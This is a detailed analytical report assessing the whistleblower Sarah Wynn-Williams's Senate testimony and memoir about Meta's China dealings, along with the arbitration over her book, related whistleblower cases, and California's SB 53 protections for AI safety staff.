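In her prepared statement, Wynn-Williams (2025) said she had seen executives decide to give the Chinese Communist Party access to users' data, including Americans'. The email from the privacy team supports this only for Chinese users' data. Its author had spoken to the China team and reported that, in exchange for being able to operate in China, Meta "will agree to grant the Chinese government access to Chinese user data". That included the data of users in Hong Kong, and Hawley said that staff discussed how to get those users to accept new terms of service.

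The phrase "will agree" indicates a position Meta was prepared to take, but it does not show that the two sides signed anything. Any company that stores Chinese users' data in China is also subject to laws that let the security services see it. But the most damaging material senators displayed on data concerns people in Hong Kong, who already had Facebook accounts and had not agreed to such access. Changing their terms so that Meta could enter another market would have taken protection away from them for the company's benefit.

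The passage that Hawley read does not mention Americans' data. When he asked whether Meta had ever compromised that data or planned to, Wynn-Williams described a technical risk. Facebook would have been slow in China if every request had to cross the Pacific, so Meta considered point-of-presence (PoP) servers, which keep copies of data close to the people who use it. If an American exchanged messages with someone in China, a copy might sit on a server in China, where the authorities could demand it. Wynn-Williams said that Meta could not keep the two countries' data apart on such servers. Hawley asked whether the Chinese government could get Americans' data, and she answered, "Through the pop servers potentially, yes."

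The evidence suggests that Meta's leaders decided to enter China despite a risk to some Americans' data, not that they decided to hand the data over. Even accepting that risk would have been reckless if they understood the danger. Wynn-Williams said that they discussed it at length and accepted it. She also described a security engineer who wrote that the arrangement crossed his own red line but not Zuckerberg's. Grassley and colleagues cite a 2015 document called "Aldrin Security Risks", in which Meta's staff listed the traditional targets of Chinese espionage, including defence secrets, intellectual property and "populations representing internal dissent". The company had therefore analysed the threat before it went further. Wynn-Williams was inferring that Zuckerberg personally knew of the warnings, since she told senators only that it was "unthinkable" he did not. Her inference is reasonable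 because he ran the project so closely.

Hawley argued that Meta may also have broken a 2012 Federal Trade Commission order that forbade it to misrepresent how well it protected users' information. The argument is weak if Meta never carried out the plan. Negotiating over terms that would break a promise to protect data does not make the promise false, although Hong Kong's users would surely have wanted to know about the negotiations.

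### The cable to Hong Kong

Wynn-Williams also said in her statement that Meta "built a physical pipeline connecting the United States and China" and ignored warnings that Beijing could use it to intercept Americans' messages. She claimed that China lacks this access today only because "Congress stepped in". She meant the Pacific Light Cable Network, a 12,800-kilometre undersea cable from Los Angeles to Hong Kong that Meta and Google supported. Meta calls her claim false. The Hill's *Whistleblower tells senators that Meta undermined US security, interests* (2025) states that the companies never completed the cable, though Data Center Dynamics reported in 2020 that most of it was already laid. The cable never opened as a route to Hong Kong.

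The executive branch stopped the cable's Hong Kong connection. The Justice Department's *Team Telecom Recommends that the FCC Deny Pacific Light Cable Network* records that in June 2020 Team Telecom, a group of federal departments chaired by the Justice Department, advised the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to refuse the connection on national security grounds. One objection was that the ultimate parent of Meta's Hong Kong partner was Dr. Peng, a telecoms company based in China, according to the *Executive Branch Recommendation for a Partial Denial and Partial Grant* (2020), a filing published by NTIA, the government's telecommunications agency. Officials also worried about how much American data would cross the cable, and expected China's intelligence services to operate openly in Hong Kong as Beijing tightened its control there, according to Nextgov's *New Team Telecom Recommendation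 Doesn’t Bode Well for U.S.-China Connections* (2020).

Congress came closest to intervening when some of its members urged Team Telecom to examine foreign companies' applications more actively. Wynn-Williams left Meta in 2017 and had no inside knowledge of the decision.

The companies withdrew their application soon afterwards, and Converge Digest reports that the Meta and Google subsidiaries applied again without Hong Kong. In 2021 the subsidiaries signed security agreements with the government for a cable to Taiwan and the Philippines. The Justice Department's *Team Telecom Recommends FCC Grant Google and Meta Licenses for Undersea Cable* says the agreements would protect Americans' data, and the FCC granted the licence. The government's objections show that the danger Wynn-Williams described was serious, but they don't show that Meta chose Hong Kong to please Beijing, since Google supported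 the same route and Hong Kong was an obvious place to land a commercial cable.

### Two answers to Congress

In 2017, Guo Wengui, a Chinese businessman living in the United States, was using Facebook to attack the Chinese leadership. By Hawley's account, Meta took down his profile that April, at first called this a temporary glitch, and made the ban permanent in September. In November, Senator Marco Rubio asked Colin Stretch, Meta's general counsel, whether the Chinese government had put any pressure on the company to block the account. Stretch replied, "No, Senator," and added that Meta had reviewed a report on the account through its regular channels and procedures.

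At the 2025 hearing, Hawley displayed notes from a conversation between Meta and a Chinese official who had asked the company to deal with Guo's page. The official said he wanted Facebook in China but others did not, so the company needed to do more in such situations to show it could "address mutual interests". The notes list Meta's options, from doing nothing to doing more than the official expected.

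The official pressured Meta by linking Guo's page to the company's chances of entering China. Hawley says this conversation took place before the page was removed, and if he is right, Stretch's "No" was false. Stretch lied only if he knew that, and American law punishes a false statement to Congress only when the speaker knows it is false. Nothing Hawley displayed shows that Stretch had seen the notes or heard about the conversation. He may have asked the team that removed the page, which could have told him truthfully that it had followed its usual procedure. Meta's leaders had a duty to find out what had happened before he testified, and to correct his testimony afterwards if it was wrong.

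The notes are weaker evidence of why Meta removed Guo's page. In a letter his office published as *‘We Look Forward to Hearing the Truth’* (2025), Senator Josh Hawley told Zuckerberg that documentary evidence proved Meta had acted because of Chinese pressure. Meta has maintained that it removed the page because Guo had published other people's personal information without their consent, which would break its rules regardless of who complained. Both explanations could be partly true if Meta enforced a real rule more eagerly because an important official was watching. Comparing Guo's case with Meta's treatment of other users who did the same would help show how much Chinese pressure mattered. Guo's 2024 fraud conviction by an American jury has no bearing on the question.

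Zuckerberg's own statement is more carefully worded. In 2018 Senator Patrick Leahy asked him in writing whether Meta would comply with Chinese demands for censorship and surveillance. According to Blumenthal, Leahy also asked whether the company had built censorship tools to enter the market. Zuckerberg answered that, because China had blocked Facebook since 2009, Meta was "not in a position to know exactly" how the government would apply its content laws if it let the company in.

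Zuckerberg's answer was misleading because it gave the impression that Meta could only guess what Chinese officials wanted. Wynn-Williams testified that Meta had by then been talking to those officials for four years and had made hundreds of decisions about how a Chinese service would work. If officials had tested the tool and asked for changes, Meta knew a great deal about what they wanted. The answer is still defensible if read literally, since the two sides had no final agreement, Chinese regulators can change their demands at any time, and the word "exactly" sets a high standard.

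Some senators also exaggerated it. Blumenthal told Wynn-Williams that Meta had denied the chief editor's "very existence" in 2018, and she agreed. The sentence he quoted avoids the question but contains no denial. Hawley said that Zuckerberg had claimed to have "no idea" of China's terms, which is also stronger than the quotation. The fair criticism is that a senator asked about a tool and got an answer about the uncertainty of Chinese law. Zuckerberg had led the project, so ignorance is a much less plausible excuse for him than for Stretch.

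### What Meta taught Chinese officials about AI

Wynn-Williams testified that Meta began briefing Chinese officials on new technologies in 2015, and that everyone from Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg down to ordinary engineers took part. She listed subjects including facial recognition, photo tagging, live video and data centre design. She confirmed that AI was also discussed but did not say how often. She worked on Meta's relations with governments at the time, so the claim falls within her own experience. According to disclosures to Grassley's office, cited in a letter by Grassley and colleagues, Meta staff also planned to meet the Chinese internet regulator in 2017 to discuss AI, virtual reality headsets and content moderation. Grassley and colleagues ask in the letter whether the meeting took place, so they evidently did not know.

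She said that the explicit goal of the briefings was "to help China outcompete American companies". When Senator Grassley asked about this, she described documents in which staff set out what Meta could offer Beijing, including expertise that would help China depend less on American suppliers such as Cisco and IBM. It is normal for a company to disparage rival suppliers to win a customer, even an unattractive one. Another line she quoted from Meta's papers is harder to see as ordinary salesmanship. It was about helping China to "increase global influence and promote the China Dream", President Xi Jinping's slogan for national revival.

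The harm depends on what the engineers disclosed. AI at Meta in 2015 largely meant software that recognised faces, objects and speech, and face recognition is plainly useful to a state that watches its citizens. But Meta had already described its face-recognition system in a public research paper in 2014. It also ran the Open Compute Project, which shares designs for servers and data centres with anyone. According to Wynn-Williams, five Chinese companies were members. A briefing that repeated published work would have given China little, but the engineers could have helped it a good deal by explaining how to make the systems work at scale.

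### Llama, the Chinese military and DeepSeek

She then drew "a straight line" from those briefings to Chinese military use of Llama. She had no first-hand knowledge of that link, because she had left Meta years before Llama existed. Reuters had reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a tool on an early version of the model. In his reply, Meta's spokesman Andy Stone did not deny the report, but said the alleged role of a "single and outdated version" was irrelevant when China was investing heavily and its companies were releasing open models of their own.

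But the researchers did not need a briefing from 2015, because Meta had made the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, available for others to download and adapt. Whether Meta should have released Llama openly is a serious question about its AI policy, and critics of the release can make their case without Project Aldrin.

In her prepared statement, Wynn-Williams said that Llama had "contributed significantly" to Chinese advances like DeepSeek, whose R1 model startled American investors in January 2025. She went further in her written answers after the hearing, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (Wynn-Williams, 2025), where she wrote that both DeepSeek's model and Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, "are built on Meta's Llama AI model" and would not be possible without it.

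Her source was an Amazon web page about running "DeepSeek-R1 distilled Llama models". Distillation trains one model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. Developers might give the teacher a hard mathematics problem, record its reasoning and answer, and train the student to produce the same text. After hundreds of thousands of such examples, a small model can solve many problems it couldn't solve before.

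The Amazon page Wynn-Williams cited is evidence that some versions of Llama learned from DeepSeek's R1, which is the reverse of her claim. According to DeepSeek's paper on R1, the company trained R1 from its own base model, DeepSeek-V3, then used about 800,000 examples to improve several smaller Llama and Qwen models. Its report on V3 describes training that model on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, without starting from Llama. The Amazon page's title does not mention Qwen 3, and Wynn-Williams gave no other source for saying that Alibaba built that model on Llama.

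In the January 2024 paper on DeepSeek's first language model, its researchers wrote that much of the detailed design followed Llama's. They had adopted choices that Meta's published work had shown to be effective, as researchers do throughout the field. This supports the claim that Llama contributed to Chinese AI, though how significantly is a matter of judgement. It doesn't show that DeepSeek built its famous model on Llama or could not have built it without Llama.

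In discussing a possible motive with Hawley, Wynn-Williams also suggested that a strong Chinese open model would let Meta argue that America needed an open champion of its own. She offered no document in support, and such a model also competes with Llama for developers. This part of the testimony should carry little weight. The error about R1 is a reason to check her technical claims, but not to doubt what she saw of Zuckerberg's dealings with Beijing.

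### The $18 billion

Wynn-Williams told senators that Meta had an $18.3 billion business in China and that its own financial filings showed China was its second biggest market. She called Meta's statement that it does not operate its services there "another lie". The figure is right, but it comes from advertisers in China, not from ads shown to people there, because Meta counts revenue by where the advertiser is. If a clothing company in Guangzhou pays to show dresses to women in Texas, Meta records the income as Chinese.

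Meta told The Hill that it regularly discloses this income, and that having advertisers in China does not mean operating services there. That is a good answer for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, but a less complete one for the company as a whole. Wynn-Williams testified that Meta launched its Oculus virtual reality business in China in 2014 with a "strategy of playing dumb". The Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations asked for records on six apps it said Meta had launched there, including Colorful Balloons, the video app Boomerang and the face-filter app MSQRD. Meta's statement that it does not operate its services in China "today" does not cover these earlier launches.

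Meta's income from Chinese advertisers came to about 11 percent of the $162 billion that Wynn-Williams gives as the company's total revenue, and Beijing could reduce it by discouraging Chinese companies from advertising on foreign networks. Meta therefore has a large financial reason not to offend the Chinese government, even though it has abandoned Project Aldrin. No document from the hearing shows Beijing using that leverage after 2017.

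Some of the money also comes from fraud. In November 2025, Reuters reported on how much Meta earned from scam advertisements overall. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Hawley then asked for a federal investigation, in *Blumenthal & Hawley Call for Federal Investigation of Meta's Profiting from Scams & Fraud* (2025), published by Blumenthal's office. The following month, Reuters reported on internal documents showing that Meta estimated in 2024 that about 19 percent of its Chinese revenue, more than $3 billion, came from advertisements for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other things it banned. A team working on the problem roughly halved that share by the end of the year. Meta then told the team to pause, in a document that mentioned "follow-up from Zuck", and disbanded the team. By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16 percent.

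Meta replied that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had wanted more effort against fraud everywhere, including in China. Reuters could not establish exactly what he had said. Even so, the episode is better evidence of Meta's present priorities than most of the 2025 testimony, because it is recent, comes from Meta's own figures, and concerns a safety measure that was working when the company stopped it. It is also a better reason to worry about the $18 billion than the idea that Meta secretly runs Facebook in China.

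### What the Senate inquiries produced

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations opened its review of the allegations eight days before Wynn-Williams testified and gave Meta until 21 April 2025 to produce its records on Project Aldrin, its communications with Chinese officials, the cable, and Chinese use of Llama. The day after the hearing, Hawley invited Zuckerberg to answer the allegations under oath at a second session. In September, Grassley and colleagues again asked for all records on Aldrin, and for a list of the accounts Meta had removed at the request of foreign governments. They were still asking whether Meta's staff had ever met the Chinese regulator.

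In July 2026, fifteen months after the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg that his subcommittee was still investigating whether Meta's executives had made false or misleading statements to Congress and whether anyone had obstructed the inquiry. In the letter, which his office published in *Hawley Demands Accountability from Meta for Retaliatory Lawfare Treatment of Whistleblower* (2026), he asked Meta to say by 14 August which facts in the whistleblower's testimony it disputed, and why. He also pointed out that no court or arbitrator had found any of her statements false. That is true but proves little, because the arbitration concerns whether she broke a contract by criticising Meta, and the contract covers true statements too.

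Meta could have cleared up several of the claims in the table by publicly answering the seventh of Hawley's requests. It has been specific when the facts favour it, as on the cable and the advertising revenue, and vague about the privacy email and the talks over Guo. A company has legal reasons to say little while senators are investigating it, but Meta's silence means the documents count against it without the context that it says they lack.

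By late 2026 the inquiries had produced one hearing, a set of displayed documents and several letters, but no published findings and no testimony from Zuckerberg on the allegations. Hawley said in 2025 that a referral to the Justice Department was possible. The two statements themselves are probably too old to prosecute, because the usual limit for federal crimes is five years, which ran out in 2022 for Stretch's answer and in 2023 for Zuckerberg's. Any obstruction of the current inquiry would be recent enough to prosecute.

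The Republicans who signed these letters are about to lose their chairmanships. Democrats will control both houses and have the power to subpoena when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). Blumenthal, the senior Democrat on the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, signed its first letter to Zuckerberg, so the inquiry could continue under Democrats. A subpoena could compel Meta to produce the full notes on Guo, the records of the view counters and whatever its engineers showed Chinese officials about AI.

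## The memoir Careless People and Meta's action against its author

Only part of *Careless People*, the memoir Sarah Wynn-Williams published in March 2025, is about China. The rest portrays Zuckerberg and the executives around him as indifferent to violence abroad, willing to profit from unhappy teenagers, and protective of a senior colleague who she says harassed her. Meta calls the book false but did not sue her for defamation, which would have put the book's truth at issue. It took her to arbitration, a private alternative to court that her contract required, for breaking a promise not to criticise the company. The promise covers true statements too, so Meta can win without disproving anything she wrote.

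### Violence in Myanmar

Facebook spread quickly through Myanmar from 2013. Meta had arranged for local phone companies to install the app on handsets, and for many people it was the only part of the internet they used. In *Complaint*, her later lawsuit against Meta, Wynn-Williams (2026) describes a 2014 post that made false claims about Muslims and led to riots and deaths. Meta's moderators had no Burmese speaker available to judge the post, so they left it up. Meta also had not published its rules in Burmese, and its software garbled Burmese text for readers outside the country. Many users reached Facebook through unofficial apps that gave them no way to report a post.

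She says she spent more than two years trying to hire someone to deal with these problems. In May 2017 her manager, Joel Kaplan, told her it was time to "move on and get over it". Meta dismissed her that August, and the next day Myanmar's army began a campaign against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, that drove more than 700,000 people out of the country.

Outside investigators confirmed much of the neglect she describes. A fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council reported in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hate and that Meta's response had been "slow and ineffective". That November, Meta published an assessment it had commissioned from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, and accepted that before 2018 it had not done enough to stop people using Facebook to incite violence. Reuters reported the same year that only two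 of the people reviewing posts for Meta in early 2015 spoke Burmese, the same number the memoir gives.

These findings give less support to her claim that Meta accelerated a genocide. The UN mission said that the extent to which Facebook posts had led to violence still needed independent examination, and it regretted that Meta could not provide figures on hate speech for the country. Wynn-Williams also states in her lawsuit that at least 700 people ran the army's propaganda on Facebook, but The New York Times reported in 2018 that as many as 700 did.

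Meta's usual reply, that the book recycles old claims, is accurate here because the company had admitted most of this seven years earlier. Kaplan's refusal to let Wynn-Williams hire is new, and it is evidence about Meta's priorities, but she is the only source for it and his reasons are missing. Sabhanaz Rashid Diya, who used to run Meta's public policy in Bangladesh, where most of the refugees went, reviewed the book for the magazine Rest of World. She called it courageous but said it glossed over Wynn-Williams's "own indifference to warnings" from people outside the United States. That is a serious criticism of someone who led policy for the Asia-Pacific region. It hurts Wynn-Williams's credibility about her own conduct more than it weakens her case against Meta, because if both women are right, two levels of management failed to act on the warnings.

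### Advertising to teenagers in distress

In 2017 the newspaper The Australian reported on a leaked document in which Meta's staff told advertisers that the company could tell when young people felt stressed, defeated or useless. Wynn-Williams says the document covered users aged 13 to 17 and included moments when they worried about their bodies. She adds that Meta tracked when girls of that age deleted selfies, and immediately showed the girls advertisements for beauty products.

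Meta first said it was investigating a "process failure". It then said that it did not offer tools to target people by their emotional state, and that a researcher in Australia had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves. Wynn-Williams calls the denial a lie. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a sales team can boast of knowing when teenagers feel worthless even if advertisers have no tool for targeting them. The boast is still evidence of what Meta's staff thought would attract advertisers.

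The claim about selfies is weaker. Wynn-Williams says at the start of her complaint that she "saw" Meta target vulnerable girls in this way, but later says she first learned of the practice after the leak, so she was passing on what she found out while Meta was handling a scandal. An engineer's record of the trigger or an advertiser's invoice would settle whether Meta did it.

She did take part in what happened next, when she asked for an independent audit of similar work around the world. Executives turned her down, telling her that lawyers had discouraged using the word "audit" in such cases. This was four years before Haugen's leak, so if her recollection is right, the caution about written records that Sattizahn and Savage described was not simply a reaction to it.

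### The harassment allegations and her dismissal

Kaplan became Wynn-Williams's manager in late 2014. She alleges that he sent her emails with sexual jokes, pressed himself against her from behind on a dance floor at a work event and, after she nearly died in childbirth, asked her on a video call where she was bleeding from. She also accuses Sheryl Sandberg, then Meta's chief operating officer, of repeatedly telling her to "come to bed" on a flight in early 2016, when Wynn-Williams was seven months pregnant, and of treating her coldly after she refused.

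Senator Chuck Grassley made some of the emails public by reproducing them in a letter to Zuckerberg in May 2025. In one, Kaplan asked Wynn-Williams about a vulgar sexual term when she was preparing for her American citizenship test. In another, after getting other executives to approve a new post on her team, he asked, "Who is your sugar daddy?" The emails show that he wrote to a subordinate in a way most employers would forbid, but they don't show that he touched her. According to Wynn-Williams, a colleague confirmed hearing Kaplan call her "sultry" on the evening of the dance. Only her own account supports the claims about the bleeding question and the flight.

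Meta investigated Kaplan in 2017 and cleared him. Its head employment lawyer, Heidi Swartz, wrote in an open letter in May 2025 that Kaplan's conduct was "above reproach". She also wrote that Wynn-Williams had made off-colour jokes herself and had raised her allegations only once Meta could no longer ignore her poor performance. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company had dismissed her for "poor performance and toxic behavior".

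The dates in her complaint allow some comparison of the two accounts:

- February 2016: she receives the highest rating open to her, and a share grant at the top of the range.
- March to August 2016: she is on maternity leave. She wakes from a coma after the birth, starts working again within weeks, and attends more than 40 meetings before the leave ends.
- August 2016: investigators working on another matter ask whether she wants them to look into Kaplan, and she says no.
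- February 2017: Kaplan gives her the lowest rating of her six years at Meta. Asked for examples, he mentions that she was unresponsive during her leave.
- June 2017: she asks for a transfer away from him. Human resources replies that the low rating rules it out.
- 28 July 2017: Meta tells her that it has found no misconduct by Kaplan. Swartz says investigators will still consider any evidence she sends.
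- 24 August 2017: Swartz dismisses her before she has sent it.

If this chronology is right, the rating does little to support Meta, because the man she accuses wrote it and held a medical emergency against her. The clearance is also weak, because Meta reached it without her evidence. Wynn-Williams is partly responsible for that. She discouraged an investigation for a year because she feared retaliation, then sent nothing in the four weeks after Swartz's invitation. Swartz claims that Wynn-Williams held back to avoid scrutiny of her own behaviour. The investigators' report and her full personnel file would do more to settle this than either side's statements. Meta promoted Kaplan, who took charge of its global affairs in January 2025.

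### How far anyone checked the book

Several former colleagues disputed scenes in the book on social media when it came out. Their posts share the memoir's weakness of relying on memories of conversations from up to 14 years before. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider complained instead that the press had already reported the most damning moments. This makes the book less valuable as news but makes those passages more reliable, because reporters had learned of the events separately.

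Stone accused Wynn-Williams of concealing the project and avoiding "the industry's standard fact-checking process". Her publisher, Macmillan, replied that the book had been thoroughly edited and vetted. Vetting in publishing usually means that lawyers read a manuscript for passages that could lead to a lawsuit. Few publishers pay anyone to check a memoir line by line, and Macmillan did not claim in its statement that it had done so.

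Meta was right that a newspaper would normally have asked the people accused for their side. By Wynn-Williams's own account, her publishers declined to show Meta an advance copy or let it examine how they had checked the book. But they had a good reason for secrecy, because if Meta had seen the manuscript months earlier, readers might have had to wait much longer for it. Macmillan announced the book on 5 March 2025. On 6 March Meta's lawyers warned the publisher that it might be liable for defamation, and on 7 March Meta asked an arbitrator to stop publication.

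### What she signed

Wynn-Williams signed a severance agreement on 7 September 2017, two weeks after Meta dismissed her. She received $780,000, according to *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* (Eslinger, 2026). In return, she accepted a non-disparagement clause that barred any "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about Meta, its managers, its products or her time there. The exception for good-faith opinions covered only non-disparaging remarks she made in the course of later work. Meta promised in the same clause not to disparage her in public. The agreement also required all disputes about it to go to arbitration.

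Meta's case follows from these terms. She was a lawyer and former diplomat who understood contracts, and she could have refused the money and kept her freedom to speak. Instead, she took it, kept it for more than seven years, and then wrote a nearly 400-page book that plainly criticises the company. Meta said in a statement that she was using the legal process to sell books, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former executive sues Meta over attempts to ‘silence’ her memoir, ‘Careless People’* (2026). Companies often pay for such clauses, and they would pay less, or nothing, if former employees could take the money and ignore the terms.

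She replies that she signed under duress. She needed the deal's health insurance for herself and two small children, and her family's immigration status had depended on her job. The dismissal had also cost her 13,167 unvested share units, now worth about $8 million. She had paid more than $329,000 in business expenses herself, including hotel rooms for Zuckerberg, and could claim the money back only if she signed. She says Meta then repaid $18,370 of it.

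Keeping the payment for years counts against her duress argument. Her argument about the expenses looks stronger, if the figures are right, because a party that seriously breaks a contract can lose the right to enforce it. She also accuses Meta of breaking its promise not to disparage her when Stone called her behaviour toxic on 10 March 2025, though Meta can reply that she broke the agreement first.

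### The emergency order

An emergency arbitrator can issue a temporary order within days, before a different arbitrator considers the full case. The American Arbitration Association appointed Nicholas Gowen to this role. He held a hearing on 11 March 2025, the day the book went on sale in the United States, and nobody appeared for Wynn-Williams.

She says Meta made sure of this. According to her complaint, it sent notice only to a defunct email address from its old employment records. It had her current personal email address, which she had used to discuss the severance agreement, and another address appeared on her website. On 12 March, the day Gowen ruled, Meta's lawyers emailed the order to her personal address, and the next day a process server brought it to her home in London. This is one side's account, but the sequence is hard to explain as an accident, because Meta reached her within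 a day of winning and could presumably have done so a few days earlier.

Gowen decided that he had no power over the publishers, who had signed no agreement with Meta, but he granted most of what the company requested against Wynn-Williams.

| | Her agreement, 2017 | Meta's request, March 2025 | Gowen's order, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical comments about Meta | Banned, with a narrow exception for opinions | Banned | Banned even if she believes them true, with exceptions that refer back to the agreement |
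| Promoting the book | Not mentioned | Banned | Banned |
| Publishing the book | Not mentioned | Banned, for the publishers too | Banned only as far as she controls it |
| Critical comments already made | No duty to withdraw them | She must withdraw them | She must withdraw those within her control |
| Who must obey | Wynn-Williams; Meta, for its own statements about her | Wynn-Williams, her agents and the publishers | Wynn-Williams, her agents and lawyers, and anyone she controls |

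Gowen found that Meta would probably succeed in its contract claim, but made no finding on whether the book was true and left the publishers free to sell it. The ruling therefore did not support Stone's announcement that it showed Wynn-Williams's "false and defamatory book should never have been published". By the end of March the book was the top-selling non-fiction title on The New York Times list, helped by the publicity from Meta's action.

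She asked Gowen to lift the order, and he refused on 31 March. By her account, he suggested that she was "not permitted to engage in informal discussions with legislators" in America or Europe, because they might repeat the book's claims in public. She still testified to the Senate nine days later. Committee staff usually find out what a witness knows through informal talks before formal testimony, so an order that blocked those talks would deprive lawmakers of information as well as harming her.

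### What counts as promotion

The two sides paused the arbitration to try mediation, but the arbitration later resumed. In March 2026 Meta complained that she had committed "flagrant violations" by speaking at British events about digital warfare and artificial intelligence. She had not mentioned Meta or the book, but other people had held up copies or used its cover in publicity. The arbitrator now in charge of the case confirmed that she could speak on those subjects. In April he added that she would probably break the order if she appeared anywhere when she knew, or should have known, that her presence was likely to encourage sales of the book.

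She then sat on stage at the Hay Festival in Wales on 31 May 2026 and said nothing throughout the discussion. The organisers had agreed not to sell the book. Meta asked for further penalties, arguing that the other two speakers were critics of the company and that her silence had drawn attention to the book.

Meta wants $1,500 for each breach of the order, her earnings from the events, and its legal fees. These are in addition to its main claim, which includes $50,000 for each breach of the non-disparagement clause. Sixteen breaches would cost her $800,000, more than the company paid her in 2017. The total depends on what the arbitrator counts as a breach, and a single book or interview can contain dozens of critical remarks.

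Meta has a fair point that an author can promote a book without naming it, and that a silent protest on a festival stage is good publicity. But its reading of the order would make it risky for Wynn-Williams to attend almost any public event. She says she has turned down hundreds of invitations and put off deciding whether to accept one from the University of Michigan to speak about AI. Since leaving Meta, she has worked largely on technology policy, so the restriction keeps someone with inside knowledge of the company out of the debate about its newest products.

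### The 2026 lawsuit

Wynn-Williams sued Meta in a federal court in California on 25 June 2026. She asked the judge to declare the severance agreement unenforceable and to stop Meta from using the same wording against any other current or former employee. The same day, she filed *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Wynn-Williams, 2026), asking the court to cancel Gowen's order and halt the arbitration.

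She argues that the order is an unconstitutional prior restraint, a ban on speech before anyone has ruled the speech unlawful. American courts almost never allow such bans. But the First Amendment restrains the government, and Meta is a private company enforcing a private contract. She therefore argues that an arbitrator exceeds his authority when he issues an order that a court could not.

She also cites two statements by Meta that she says she relied on when she decided to write. In 2018 the company said it would stop forcing employees to arbitrate claims of sexual harassment. In 2022 its board told shareholders that it did not require employment agreements with non-disparagement clauses that would stop staff discussing conduct at work. But the 2018 statement concerned claims that employees bring, and this claim is Meta's. The 2022 statement referred to employment agreements, not to severance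 deals signed years before. A reader might well have taken the two statements as signs that Meta's attitude had changed, but it is less clear that either was a promise to her.

The federal Ending Forced Arbitration of Sexual Assault and Sexual Harassment Act of 2022 lets people who allege sexual harassment avoid arbitration agreements they signed before the dispute arose. It did not help another former Meta employee, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Manager Must Arbitrate Reprisal Claim Over Sex Bias Reports* (2025), because a judge in Manhattan found that his lawsuit had not adequately alleged sexual harassment. Wynn-Williams would meet that requirement more easily. But she also had to persuade the court that a fight over a book with long chapters on China and Myanmar is a dispute about harassment, and that this dispute arose after she signed the agreement, even though the alleged harassment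 came earlier.

Another of Wynn-Williams's arguments relies on a 2024 ruling against non-disparagement terms that Meta had offered to departing staff. The ruling came from a judge at the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces workers' right to organise. The law behind it does not protect supervisors, so Wynn-Williams has to show that she was not one. This explains why the complaint repeatedly states that she could not hire anyone on her own judgement, although she was a director of global public policy. That claim is in tension with her account of losing her authority to hire and supervise staff when Kaplan turned against her.

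The judge did not need to resolve these questions. According to *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight* (Atkins, 2026), the judge ruled on 4 September 2026 that Wynn-Williams had waived her challenge to the interim order by taking part "thoroughly" in the arbitration for more than a year before suing. Courts apply this rule to stop people from arbitrating a dispute and going to court only if they lose. She had objected to the arbitration in 2025, but she had also asked Gowen to lift his order, joined the mediation and contested Meta's request for penalties.

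The ruling is about timing and doesn't settle whether the book is true. Even a complete victory for Meta in the arbitration wouldn't settle that. According to the Los Angeles Times, Meta said in its June statement on the lawsuit that an arbitrator had "already ruled" that the book broke the agreement. That overstates Gowen's finding, which was provisional. The arbitrator had scheduled the full hearing for October 2026. Arbitration is private, so the public may learn the result only if one side releases it or asks a court to enforce it.

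### Attaullah Baig and WhatsApp

Attaullah Baig, who says he was head of security at WhatsApp, sued Meta in September 2025, alleging that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' personal data and could copy it without leaving a trace. The data included contact details and profile photographs, but not the text of messages, which WhatsApp encrypts. He also says that Meta did too little about hackers who were taking over more than 100,000 accounts a day. He raised these concerns with his managers and wrote to Zuckerberg, then complained to the SEC, the stock market regulator. Meta dismissed him in February 2025.

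WhatsApp's spokesman Carl Woog called Baig's claims a "familiar playbook", in which someone loses a job for poor performance and then makes distorted claims. Meta said Baig had overstated his seniority and the Labor Department had already rejected his retaliation complaint. The department's finding supports Meta, but it does not bind a federal court, which considers the evidence afresh.

Baig could go to court because he sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders and cancels any earlier agreement to arbitrate such a claim. Meta has accused Baig, like Wynn-Williams, of performing badly. Under the Act, though, if Baig shows that his report contributed to his dismissal, Meta must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway.

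### What protects an AI employee at Meta

A researcher in Meta Superintelligence Labs who discovered a serious danger in late 2026 would have more protection than Wynn-Williams had in 2017, provided the law covered both that kind of danger and the person who received the report. The main new law is California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that Meta's largest Muse models very probably exceed.

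SB 53 bars such a company from punishing covered employees for certain disclosures or using a contract to prevent those disclosures. Employees may report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or a manager with power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines that as a foreseeable risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, for example because a model helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for reports and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they have done in response.

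The law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It would not cover a contractor, or an engineer on the advertising side who came across an alarming test result. Most of the harms that Meta's earlier whistleblowers described would also fall outside it. If a safety researcher found that Muse was encouraging teenagers to starve themselves, the harm would be serious but hard to fit into a definition built around a single disaster. Older Californian law might protect the researcher for reporting a suspected crime or breach of regulations, but only if an existing rule covered the chatbot's behaviour.

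SB 53 is more useful against dishonesty about extreme risks. It requires large developers to publish how they manage these risks and forbids materially false or misleading statements about the risks. If Meta claimed that Muse had passed a test of whether it helps users make biological weapons, when its own staff had recorded a failure, a safety researcher could report the claim without proving that a catastrophe was likely.

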